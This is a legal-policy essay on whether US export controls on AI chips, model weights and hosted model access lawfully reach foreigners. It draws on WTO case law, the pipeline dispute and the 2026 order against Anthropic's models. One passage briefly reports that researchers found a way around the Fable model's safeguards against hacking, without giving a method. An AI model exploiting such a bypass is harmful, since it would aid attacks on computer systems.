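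The **protective principle** covers acts by foreigners abroad that are "directed against the security of the state" or a few other fundamental interests. Section 412's examples, set out in H2O's *United States v. Campbell*, include espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and conspiring to break its customs laws. US export controls on foreigners depend mainly on this principle. It is also the easiest principle to stretch, because a government can describe almost any advanced technology as a security matter. The next section discusses how far anyone can test such a description.

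None of these bases depends on whether a measure is ad hoc or general, so a letter to one company needs the same kind of connection as a rule for the whole world.

### Reasonableness, and what replaced it

The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published in 1987, added a further condition. Under its section 403, a state with a recognised connection still could not regulate if doing so would be unreasonable. The drafters listed eight factors:

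- how closely the activity is linked to the regulating state's territory, including by its effects there;
- the ties of nationality, residence or business between that state and the people it regulates or protects;
- what kind of activity it is, how much regulating it matters to the state, and how widely other states regulate it and approve of doing so;
- any justified expectations that the regulation would protect or upset;
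- how important the regulation is to the international system;
- whether it fits that system's traditions;
- how much interest another state has in regulating the same activity;
- how likely a conflict with another state's rules is.

If two states had reasonable claims but incompatible rules, each had to weigh its own interest against the other's and was supposed to give way if the other's was clearly greater.

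These factors come closer to the sanctions-framework distinction than the bases do. A company can plan around a published rule more easily than around an unexpected letter, which bears on its justified expectations. An aim that many states share also counts in a regulation's favour. But a regulator could do well on both counts and still fail the factors concerning territory, nationality and conflict with other states' rules.

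The American Law Institute abandoned this test as a statement of international law in 2018. Dodge explains that the drafters found too little evidence that states balance interests case by case because they think international law requires it. The remaining principle, section 405, is domestic and allows US courts to read a statute narrowly out of respect for other countries. Ryngaert accepts the drafters' reading of state practice but warns that the domestic version favours US interests, because interference with another country can count as reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest. Ryngaert still thinks a duty to be reasonable can be derived from general principles of international law, such as proportionality and the ban on abusing a right.

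Feld treats reasonableness as a matter of comity, the courtesy that states extend to each other without being legally obliged to. That seems the safer description of the present law. On this view, the eight factors are still useful for judging whether a control is justified, but a state that ignores them has not necessarily broken international law.

### Ranking AI controls by connection

The table arranges AI controls from the closest connection with the regulating state to the most distant, taking the United States as the regulator.

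| What the state regulates | Example | Possible basis | Where the support gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic provider | BIS orders a US company to end hosted access for foreigners | Territory and nationality | Separate foreign companies that the provider owns |
| An item leaving the territory | A US company ships chips or sends model weights to Malaysia | Territory | Conditions meant to bind the buyer after delivery |
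| Re-export of an item of domestic origin | The Malaysian buyer sells those chips to a firm in Jakarta | Protective principle, sometimes effects | Sales that pose no serious security risk |
| A foreign item made with domestic technology | A Taiwanese factory uses US machinery to make a chip for China | Protective principle | Harmless products sold to ordinary buyers |
| A foreigner's service performed with such an item | A Malaysian data centre rents time on that chip to a Chinese developer | Protective principle | Ordinary commercial computing |

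International law gives little basis for objecting to an order to a domestic provider. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cut off people all over the world, but it regulated a company in California. Controls on shipments are nearly as easy to justify, since the chips are in the United States when the exporter applies for a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions.

The legal basis for US control changes once the chips arrive in Malaysia. The dealer there is not American, the sale to Jakarta takes place outside US territory, and the only remaining link is the chips' US origin. The Restatement does not include origin among its usual bases for jurisdiction, so the United States has to show a threat or a substantial effect. That is fairly easy if the buyer in Jakarta is fronting for a military laboratory, but very hard if the buyer is a bank that wants to detect card fraud.

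The foreign direct product rule relies on an even weaker link, the origin of the technology used to make the item. The abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights extended the same reasoning to certain weights trained abroad on advanced chips.

Remote compute adds one more step, because a foreign operator lets a foreign customer use the chip. The customer might train a model that someone later uses to attack US networks, or one that recommends videos. The November 2026 rule covers only very large amounts of computing power for companies from China and other D:5 countries. That makes the security argument more plausible than it would be for all rented computing, but the argument still depends on a prediction about what these customers will do.

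Enforcement also gets harder further down the table. Dodge notes that a state may not enforce its law on another's territory without consent, so BIS inspectors cannot enter the Malaysian data centre unless Malaysia agrees. BIS can still penalise the operator through any US assets it holds, or cut off its supply of chips.

Ranking these measures by the sanctions-framework distinction would nearly reverse this order. The June letter was ad hoc but has the strongest connection in the table. The rule on remote compute has the weakest connection as applied to foreign operators, even though it is a published framework with a stated security aim.

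### The Siberian pipeline

Governments have argued about origin before. In the early 1980s, West European companies were helping to build a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), US officials worried that the Soviet Union would spend the revenue on Western high technology, and offered the Europeans American coal and nuclear power as substitutes. President Reagan also wanted to punish Moscow for the military crackdown in Poland. On 22 June 1982, the Commerce Department extended its export controls on oil and gas equipment to much of European industry.

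The new regulations applied abroad in three ways. Foreigners needed US permission to re-export American equipment to the Soviet Union. Foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans needed it even for goods with no American content. European manufacturers needed it for products made with American technical data, if they paid royalties for the data or had agreed by contract to follow US export rules. That July, a British minister told the House of Commons that firms using technology under licence from US companies would be at risk (Hansard, 1982).

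The European Community replied in August with a legal note, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982). Its central claim was that "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". The Community argued that a compressor in France was under French law, whoever had designed it, and that American shareholders did not give a French company US nationality. It relied on the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, in which the International Court of Justice gave priority to a company's place of incorporation and registered office.

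Supporters of the controls answered that European firms had consented to them. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* pointed out that the firms had signed contracts with US suppliers restricting their use of the technology, and urged Washington to prosecute any firm that broke them. This is a serious argument, because nobody had forced the firms to sign. The European Communities replied that a company cannot sign away its government's right to object. A private contract may entitle the supplier to damages, but it does not give the supplier's government the power to legislate in France.

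The lawyers also rejected the two remaining bases for jurisdiction. They argued that selling equipment for a Siberian pipeline had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States. The protective principle did not apply, they said, because the US government itself was not claiming to defend its security, since the Commerce Department had issued the regulations under the foreign-policy section of its statute and not the national-security section.

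American business also disliked the measure. According to another Congressional Research Service paper (1982), the head of the US Chamber of Commerce called it unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive. Reagan lifted the controls that November, and no international court ruled on them.

The episode is good evidence that states did not accept origin as a sufficient connection in 1982. It is weaker evidence about chips in 2026, because BIS now relies on national security, an argument the Commerce Department did not use then. European governments also object much less now. Institut Montaigne's *US Extraterritoriality* (2024) observes that US export controls reach European firms that use American software, components or processes, and that the EU has been reluctant to challenge them, partly because it fears weakening US security guarantees. Silence can help a new custom form, but it counts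 for less if governments keep quiet because they need protection.

### How the foreign direct product rule lost a limit

The United States adopted its first foreign direct product rule in 1959. In *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Teter (2026) traces how the rule grew and argues that part of it now probably violates international law, or soon will.

Whether a version of the rule applies depends on what the foreign product is, what technology went into making it, and where or to whom it is going. The traditional national-security version sets a condition on each. The product must be on a control list for security reasons, it must have been made directly from controlled US technology or in a plant that depends on such technology, and it must be going to a country of concern. An ordinary office printer falls outside this version because it is not on the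 list for security reasons, even if US equipment made every part of it.

In 2020 the first Trump administration wrote a version for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and other parties on BIS's Entity List. It dropped the product test, so a seller needs a licence for any product that was made, directly or indirectly, with specified US technology and is going to a designated company. Teter counts more than 150 Huawei-related entities under this version, nearly 100 that BIS accuses of supporting China's AI industry, and over a dozen chip factories.

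Removing the product test matters so much because the technology test excludes little. Chip factories all over the world use US machinery, and nearly all electronic products contain chips. Teter gives the example of a French robot vacuum cleaner. If it contains a cheap chip from a factory that uses covered US machinery, the French seller could need US government permission to sell it to Inspur, a Chinese computer maker on the list.

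The Seagate case shows that BIS uses the rule on ordinary goods. Seagate, a hard disk drive maker incorporated in Ireland, lawfully sent machines for coating disks to its factories in Singapore. It then sold finished drives to Huawei. The drives were in the EAR's residual category, for goods that appear on no control list. But the machines were the product of controlled US technology, so the drives counted as indirect products of that technology. In 2023 Seagate settled for $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty in BIS's history.

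Teter uses the case to show how long the chain of causes can be. It is a good example of that, but a weaker one of jurisdiction over foreigners. BIS penalized Seagate's California company as well as its Singapore company, so nationality would support at least some of the penalty. And because Seagate settled, no court examined the theory. The rule does not require an American defendant, though. A company with no American factory, employees or exports can face US criminal charges, as Morvillo Abramowitz's *Export Controls Without Borders* warns.

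Teter does not think the whole rule is unlawful. A ban on sending military products to a military buyer fits the protective principle. A rule that names dangerous products and restricts them for many buyers probably fits it too, since states have wide latitude to decide what threatens them. That covers much of what matters for AI, because the version of the rule for advanced computing still has a product test, based on a chip's processing power and how densely that power is packed. Teter would even allow a ban on selling anything useful to a missile manufacturer in Beijing, but objects to restricting every product for an ever-growing list of commercial buyers.

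The objection is clearest in the case of the extension to affiliates. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies in which listed parties together own at least 50%, then suspended the extension that November as part of a deal with China. Teter points out that it would cover a half British-owned company if fifty listed companies held 1% each, although none of them could control it. It would miss a company in which one listed party held 49% and thousands of small shareholders held the rest, where diversion is a much more realistic danger.

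The affiliates rule is a difficult case for the distinction between sanctions and frameworks. It is a general framework because it applies one published formula to every company. Teter objects that BIS would no longer have to examine whether each company is actually diverting goods. In this case, the connection with US security comes from the individual decision, so applying a general formula removes it.

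Teter also argues that the rule exceeds US law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and Teter reads this phrase as limiting that jurisdiction to what international law allows. Cremean (2026) reads the same Act as giving US regulators authority overseas, including through the foreign direct product rule. If Cremean is right, the rule is lawful under US law, but Congress cannot decide by statute what other states must accept.

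### The case for the rule

Defenders of extraterritorial controls have a strong reply for advanced chips. If the United States could control only shipments from its own territory, a factory in Taiwan could use American machines to make the same chip that an American company may not send to China, and ship it there. The ban would move the sale to another country and leave the danger unchanged. Defenders argue that if a state may protect itself against a threat, it must be able to stop foreigners from supplying that threat with the state's own technology.

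The protective principle has never required hostility, so it could cover a Taiwanese manufacturer that sells chips only for profit and does not aim to harm the United States. The United States may prosecute a printer in another country who forges dollars, even if the printer only wants money. On this view, jurisdiction depends on the foreseeable danger to the state, and the US connection with the technology gives the United States an additional reason to act.

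The analogy with forgery holds for only some products. Forged dollars harm the United States whoever ends up with them. A cluster of advanced chips is dangerous if certain buyers get it, and a government can reasonably decide not to wait to see whether they do. A hard drive or a vacuum cleaner is dangerous only if the buyer is, so the seller's government is entitled to ask what the United States knows about that buyer. The defence therefore works best for the narrow controls that Teter already accepts.

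Defenders can also appeal to practice, since the United States has enforced such rules for years and its allies have mostly tolerated them. But a custom needs more than one active state, and Voetelink (2022) describes the United States as by far the most active in applying export controls to foreigners. China objects loudly, and some legal opinion is also critical. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, published by Conflict of Laws, lists the foreign direct product rule, as applied to foreign companies abroad, among three US practices that appear to violate customary law.

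The allies' own conduct suggests that an easier route is for each country to control its own exporters. In January 2023 the United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment themselves, as Institut Montaigne recounts. A Dutch rule for a Dutch manufacturer is supported by territory and nationality, so it doesn't have to rely on where the technology originated. Washington used pressure to obtain these restrictions, which raises other questions but doesn't weaken either country's jurisdiction over its own exporters.

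### Conditions on access to a market

The EU often influences conduct abroad by a different technique, which the legal scholar Joanne Scott named "territorial extension". Such a rule applies only if there is some connection with the regulating state's territory, but officials look at conduct elsewhere to decide whether a company has complied. For instance, a state might admit a foreign AI model to its market only if the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities during training, wherever the training took place.

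The best-known dispute concerned a 2008 directive that required airlines to account for the greenhouse gases from any flight that took off or landed at an EU airport, including emissions outside European airspace. Airlines challenged it, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the landing or take-off was a sufficient territorial link. Feld reports that the European Commission nevertheless suspended the scheme for such flights to give international negotiations a chance. According to López-Jacoiste Diaz's summary of the case law, the court accepts an extension of EU law if the legislation expressly provides for it, it protects a general interest of the EU, and there is a territorial connection. The first two conditions resemble the idea of a general framework with a public-interest aim, but they are tests of EU law, and the court still requires a territorial connection.

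Territorial extension resembles controls based on origin, because in both a state uses something foreigners want, whether customers or technology, to influence what they do elsewhere. The two differ in timing. An airline renews its connection with the EU every time it lands in Paris, and can end it by dropping the route. A factory owner who bought American machines in 2015 could avoid a rule written in 2020 only by no longer using them.

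It also matters whether the state imposes a condition or a command, because a command with penalties needs more justification than a refusal to deal. EU officials who keep a product out act at their own border, whereas BIS governs a sale between two other countries when it fines a foreign company for making it. But BIS could achieve much the same result by refusing to license new machinery for any factory that supplies Huawei. Territory would support that condition on access to American exports about as well as it supports a condition on access to the European market. Basing a control on technology rather than market access therefore doesn't by itself make it different in kind, since a state can attach either a condition or a command to an item's origin.

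Some object even to a state withholding export privileges. In 1982 the European Communities called it an unacceptable interference that European companies had to carry out US policy or lose their export privileges in the United States. The EU's own conditions can be just as broad. Its 2024 directive on corporate sustainability requires foreign companies with enough turnover in the EU to look for human-rights and environmental harms in their operations elsewhere. Critics of territorial extension warn of "nearly universal jurisdiction", a phrase Feld quotes, because a large company has some link with almost every important market. In March 2025 a US senator, Bill Hagerty, proposed a blocking law against the directive.

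## Can a stated security or public-interest aim be tested?

The protective principle and the sanctions-framework distinction both depend on a government's stated aim. Any government can state a respectable aim, so an aim should count only if someone can check it. Trade tribunals have the most experience of checking such aims. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to restrict trade in certain ways, with exceptions for aims such as health, conservation and security. When a state relies on an exception, a panel has to decide how much of its explanation to accept.

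The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods. Its Article XI forbids most bans and licensing restrictions on exports as well as imports, so a US rule that blocks chip exports to another member needs an exception. Article XX provides exceptions for listed public-interest aims, and Article XXI provides them for security.

### Shrimp, turtles and the public-interest exceptions

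Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets unless the net has a turtle excluder device, a kind of trapdoor that lets them out. In 1987 the United States began requiring its own trawlers to protect turtles, mainly by using these devices. A 1989 law, Section 609, banned shrimp imports from countries that the State Department had not certified. To be certified, a country whose trawlers were likely to encounter turtles had to show that its rules were comparable to the American ones. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

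The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, decided the case in 1998. It first considered the aim of Section 609. Article XX covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, and the judges found a "close and real" relationship between Section 609 and saving turtles. They found this because trawling was a significant cause of turtle deaths, the ban exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp caught without harming turtles, and American fishers were under similar rules.

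The law then had to satisfy the opening clause of Article XX, known as the chapeau. This clause forbids states from applying a measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States argued that its conservation goal also justified treating countries differently. The judges disagreed because, in their view, a legitimate aim cannot excuse the way officials apply a measure, even one that is fair on its face.

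American officials applied the shrimp import rule rigidly, certifying only countries with essentially the same programme as the United States and taking no account of other ways to protect turtles. They even excluded shrimp caught with approved devices if the country was uncertified. The judges found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and concluded that the United States was more concerned with getting other governments to adopt its rules.

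The United States had also negotiated unequally. It concluded a turtle convention with countries in the Americas, and gave fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt and more technical help than it gave others. The four complainants had four months to adapt, and India alone had about 47,000 mechanised nets.

Finally, the procedure was unfair. Countries had no formal chance to answer the case against them, received no written reasons and could not appeal. A government whose application failed found out only because its country was missing from the published list.

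In 1999 the State Department revised its guidelines to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to the American one. It also began telling applicants its provisional findings and letting them respond. The United States opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean as well. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the revised measure, even though the import ban was still in force and the talks had not produced a binding treaty. It held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith, but did not have to reach an agreement.

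The statute and its aim were the same in both cases. Section 609 had a genuine conservation purpose and was a published rule for every shrimp-exporting country, so it would have counted as legitimate under the sanctions-framework distinction in 1998 as well as in 2001. None of the faults that the judges found would have been identified by applying that distinction.

A control on AI could have the same faults. Suppose a government allowed chip exports only to data centres that installed one American company's monitoring software, and refused a Dutch operator whose own system caught just as many suspicious customers. The aim might be sound, but the refusal would repeat the mistake of excluding shrimp caught with approved devices.

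### What the security exception leaves to the state

A government that controls AI chips will probably rely on Article XXI instead, because it requires less. It allows a member to take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

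Governments disagree about how much the words "it considers" cover. The United States says they cover everything, so a panel has nothing to review once a state invokes the exception. Canada accepts that each country determines its own security interests but says it must do so in good faith. The Canadian Bar Association describes both positions in its account of the case that first tested them.

Ukraine brought that case in 2016. Russia had forced Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to detour through Belarus, and had banned some from its territory altogether. The WTO panel rejected the American reading in its report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found one because relations between the two countries had deteriorated since 2014 into what the UN General Assembly recognised as a situation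 involving armed conflict.

The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, subject to good faith. Teter stresses the panel's warning that a state may not escape its trade obligations by relabelling trade interests as security interests. Russia's measure also had to be at least a plausible way to protect the interests it named. How much a state must explain depends on how close the situation is to war. Russia said little about what it was protecting, but the panel accepted this because the conflict was so serious, and Russia won.

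This is a weak test of motive. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the dispute, finds obvious economic motives for the transit restrictions and questions whether Russia applied them in good faith. A state with mixed motives can evidently pass if there is a real conflict and the measure has some believable connection to it.

A state can still fail the test. In 2020 another panel applied the same wording, which also appears in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, to Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar. Saudi authorities had refused to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's sports channels. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, but saw no connection between this refusal and protecting Saudi security.

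The United States lost two groups of cases in December 2022. In the first, over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, US officials argued that global excess capacity was destroying American mills that the armed forces might need. The panels found that this was not an emergency in international relations, which has to be comparable in gravity to war. The second was over a US requirement that goods made in Hong Kong be marked "China", introduced after China imposed a national security law there in 2020. The panel held that an emergency means a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states, and found that relations had not deteriorated that far because the United States and Hong Kong still cooperated in many areas.

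The table sets out how the two exceptions differ, as WTO tribunals read them.

| Question | Public-interest exceptions (Article XX) | Security exception (Article XXI) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the treaty recognise the aim? | The panel decides | The state defines its security interests, in good faith |
| Does the measure serve the aim? | The panel looks for a real link, and for some aims asks whether the measure is necessary | The panel asks only whether the link is plausible |
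| Do the required circumstances exist? | The treaty requires no special circumstances | The panel decides, for example, whether there is an emergency |
| Do officials treat countries fairly and give them a hearing? | The panel decides, under the chapeau | The article has no such condition |

The last row matters most for AI controls. A government that wants to stop models helping people make pathogens could rely on Article XX's exception for human life and health, but it would owe foreign countries fair treatment and some due process. If it calls the same measure a security measure, the chapeau, which imposes those duties, does not apply.

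The emergency ground would be difficult for the United States to use against China. The two countries' presidents struck a trade deal in late 2025, and their governments have since extended it, so it is hard to describe relations as near breakdown. The ground for military supplies fits chips better, but a panel would have to decide how far "indirectly" extends, which none of the rulings described here settles. For instance, it might have to decide whether the word covers a Chinese cloud company with thousands of commercial customers and one military one.

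After the Russian case, Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* suggested that the United States might have to revisit its claim to be beyond review. A trade-law blog post, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), predicted that the United States would probably not comply with a ruling against its steel tariffs. As predicted, the US Trade Representative's office rejected the panels' reasoning in 2022 and said the tariffs would stay.

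### When a foreigner buys a service

GATT covers chips and servers because they are goods. A company that rents out computing time or answers prompts from its own servers is selling a service, so remote compute and hosted access may fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Model weights are harder to classify because WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good or a service.

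The GATS gives a foreign customer much less protection. It has no general ban on export restrictions like GATT's Article XI, and its main duties protect foreign suppliers. A member must treat the suppliers of all other members alike, and must open its market to them in the sectors it has listed. When the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the people who lost access were customers. Their governments would struggle to name a GATS duty that the United States had broken, and without a breach, the United States would not need an exception.

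The November 2026 rule on remote compute is easier to challenge because BIS wrote it as a control on goods. According to National Law Review, the licence requirement applies to the chips a data centre uses, not the computing time it sells. A panel could examine the restriction on chips under GATT and the effect on the operator's business under the GATS. In a 1997 dispute over bananas, the Appellate Body held that both treaties can apply to one measure.

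The GATS exceptions closely follow those in GATT. Article XIV lists public-interest aims, including public order, health and privacy, and has almost the same chapeau. A state may invoke public order only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Article XIV *bis*, on security, repeats GATT's words "which it considers necessary" and its grounds of nuclear materials, war and emergency. The military ground covers services that directly or indirectly provision a military establishment, so it could apply to computing time that a military laboratory rents.

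In the best-known case on Article XIV, Antigua challenged a US ban on foreign gambling websites. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown the ban was even-handed, because another US law appeared to let American companies take online bets on horse races. How a state treats its own companies is therefore good evidence about its aim. A regulator that blocked a foreign AI model as unsafe but allowed an equally unsafe domestic one would face the same objection.

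### The Affiliates Rule as a test of motive

A government's later conduct can also cast doubt on the aim it stated. The clearest example is the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS wrote that listed companies could escape the restrictions by creating new subsidiaries, which it then had to find and list one by one. It wrote in a heading that protecting national security and foreign policy "Necessitates Adoption of the Affiliates Rule, or a Stricter Rule", and it asked the public whether the ownership threshold should be lower than 50%.

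Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the suspension among American concessions, alongside tariff cuts. China agreed, among other things, to buy at least 12 million tonnes of US soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. It also agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. BIS's formal notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), gave no reason for the change and did not mention China. In it, BIS committed to keep evaluating the security interests at stake.

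Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) warned companies that the restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent complained that China had not met all its commitments and hinted that China might buy more American farm products, according to Yeni Safak's *US and China extend trade truce to January 10*. On 9 November BIS extended the suspension to 10 January as well.

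BIS again gave no substantive reason for extending the suspension, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out, and did not consider public comments on the rule. The restrictions will return in January 2027 unless BIS suspends them again. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that the rule will remain a negotiating tool either way.

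Teter thinks the security justification was probably a pretext, because the US government would not have given up the rule for economic concessions in the original bargain if it had believed the rule was necessary for national security. Using a pretext would violate the requirement of good faith.

Defenders of the rule can reply that governments often bargain over security measures, and that a government may sensibly give up some protection to get something that protects it more. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy whole classes of missiles that each had defended as vital, and nobody concludes from this that the missiles had served a trade purpose.

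China's concessions were also partly about security and public health. China promised general licences for exports of rare earths, which arms manufacturers need for guided missiles and fighter aircraft, and of gallium and germanium, which also have military uses. It also promised to stop shipping certain chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl. An American official could honestly have believed that the rule improved national security and that a reliable supply of rare earths improved it more.

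This reply rebuts the charge that the rule was a pretext from the start, because a later bargain is weak evidence of why BIS adopted the rule in September. BIS also kept its power to list individual subsidiaries by name, so it could still act against a company it caught diverting goods.

But the reply does not show that national security made this rule or a stricter one *necessary*. The government has managed without either for more than a year and has not explained what changed. It is also hard for defenders to explain why BIS suspended the whole rule, including for affiliates of listed Russian companies, when the deal was with China. Perhaps that was easier to draft, but BIS has not given that or any other explanation.

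A WTO panel applying the test from the Russian case might not object to any of this. Ownership limits are a plausible way to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, even if the 50% formula is crude. The bargain would matter more to whether the United States acted in good faith, but the panels have said little about what evidence would prove bad faith. The United States would probably have more trouble showing that the rule was connected with military supplies or an emergency.

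The sanctions-framework distinction does not depend on the deal, so the Affiliates Rule would count as legitimate both before and after it. An observer who looked at what the government did as well as what it said would at least ask BIS why it could put off dealing with the danger.

### Who could hear a complaint?

In December 2022 China requested WTO consultations, the first stage of a dispute, over the chip controls that the United States had introduced that October. The case, DS615, also covers related services and technologies, and it has not produced a ruling. In June 2026 Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* noted that no WTO panel had yet applied GATT to export controls on AI chips.

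Even if China won, the United States could block the ruling indefinitely by appealing it. A panel's ruling has no force until the appeal is over, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has for years blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023, and those appeals cannot go forward. The EU, China and other members set up a substitute appeals process using arbitration in 2020, so they can still get final rulings against one another, but the United States has not joined it.

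Other courts offer few further options for challenging US controls. Teter explains that the International Court of Justice could hear a claim that the controls violate another country's sovereignty only if the United States consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it. Sovereign immunity would bar a foreign government's suit in a US court, and the US statute that implements the WTO agreements does not let private parties use them to challenge a federal agency. Companies can sometimes bring claims under ordinary US law, but no court is clearly available to hear a foreign government's objection to the reach of American jurisdiction.

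A Völkerrechtsblog article builds a broader argument on this gap, using the January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights as its example. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips freely, and countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. Every other country, including most of the Global South, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 top-end chips over three years unless its companies got licences or its government made a deal with Washington. The article argues that a country in the middle tier had no international forum in which to contest its place, no right to an explanation and no appeal.

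BIS has since rescinded that rule, but the objection still applies to its replacement, which requires licences for certain chips going to five named countries. Anyone may send BIS comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in effect, and BIS decides how much weight to give the comments.

Affected countries have a forum in law, because any WTO member can still bring a case before a panel, but in practice they have almost none, since the United States can block the result. Whether they are owed reasons seems to depend on which exception the restricting state invokes. In the shrimp case, where the United States relied on the public-interest exceptions, the judges expected it to give foreign governments a hearing and reasons. They drew partly on a GATT rule that members must administer their trade laws fairly. A state that successfully invokes the security exception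 is excused from GATT's other duties too, so it is hard to see what would oblige it to explain itself to a country it has restricted.

The article proposes that states should at least publish the basis for such classifications, let affected countries help set the criteria, and provide some form of review. It concedes that powerful countries would still have the most influence over those criteria. The proposal is partly modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 1996 replaced a closed Cold War committee of Western allies with a larger group that publishes its control lists.

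Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia has in effect blocked new controls on emerging technologies since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which is one reason why the United States now acts alone or with a few allies. A country that others have good reason to restrict should not have a veto over the restriction. Under the shrimp ruling, the United States had to negotiate seriously, listen to the countries it excluded and give them its reasons, but it could keep its import ban even if they never agreed.

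## Was the June 2026 order cutting off foreign users of two AI models legitimate?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. The department singled out one company, acted at once and published no reasons. The order regulated an American company, and the serious objections to it concern legal authority, evidence and fairness more than jurisdiction over foreigners. That makes the case harder than one would expect from the sanctions-framework distinction.

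### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, so the company offered it to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking, and the government heard about it. An administration official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But a person close to the company said that officials had helped to test Fable beforehand and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk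 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). These accounts could both be true, since the approval would have come before anyone knew of the bypass.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday evening. He required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

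Sources disagree about how the restrictions ended. Mayer Brown says Lutnick's second letter came one week after the first, but it came two weeks after. S&P Global (2026) calls the eventual outcome a partial reversal, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" for both models.

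| Date | Who needed a licence | Fable 5 in practice | Mythos 5 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nobody | Open to the public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Every foreign person, for both models | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | As before, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff | Off for everyone | Returning to listed US organisations |
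| 30 June | Nobody | Off until the next day | Available to a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Nobody | Open to the public | Available again, with wider partner access still under discussion the day before |

The exemption of 26 June mattered for American organisations' foreign employees, whom the letter covered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Those organisations had never needed a licence for their American staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. After 30 June no licence requirement limited Mythos, although Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners, including foreign ones, should get it.

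Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter set no criteria for reinstating the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

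### Two legal provisions with different limits

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. A military-intelligence rule, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send an is-informed letter about specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain the item. An emerging-technology provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. Dawn reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used that provision before.

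Lutnick named the kind of risk that the military-intelligence rule requires but offered no facts to show that it existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would assist. This is compatible with both news accounts of his reasons. A Bloomberg story in News Times said that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while a Reuters story in Dawn said that he pointed to possible use by foreign military intelligence.

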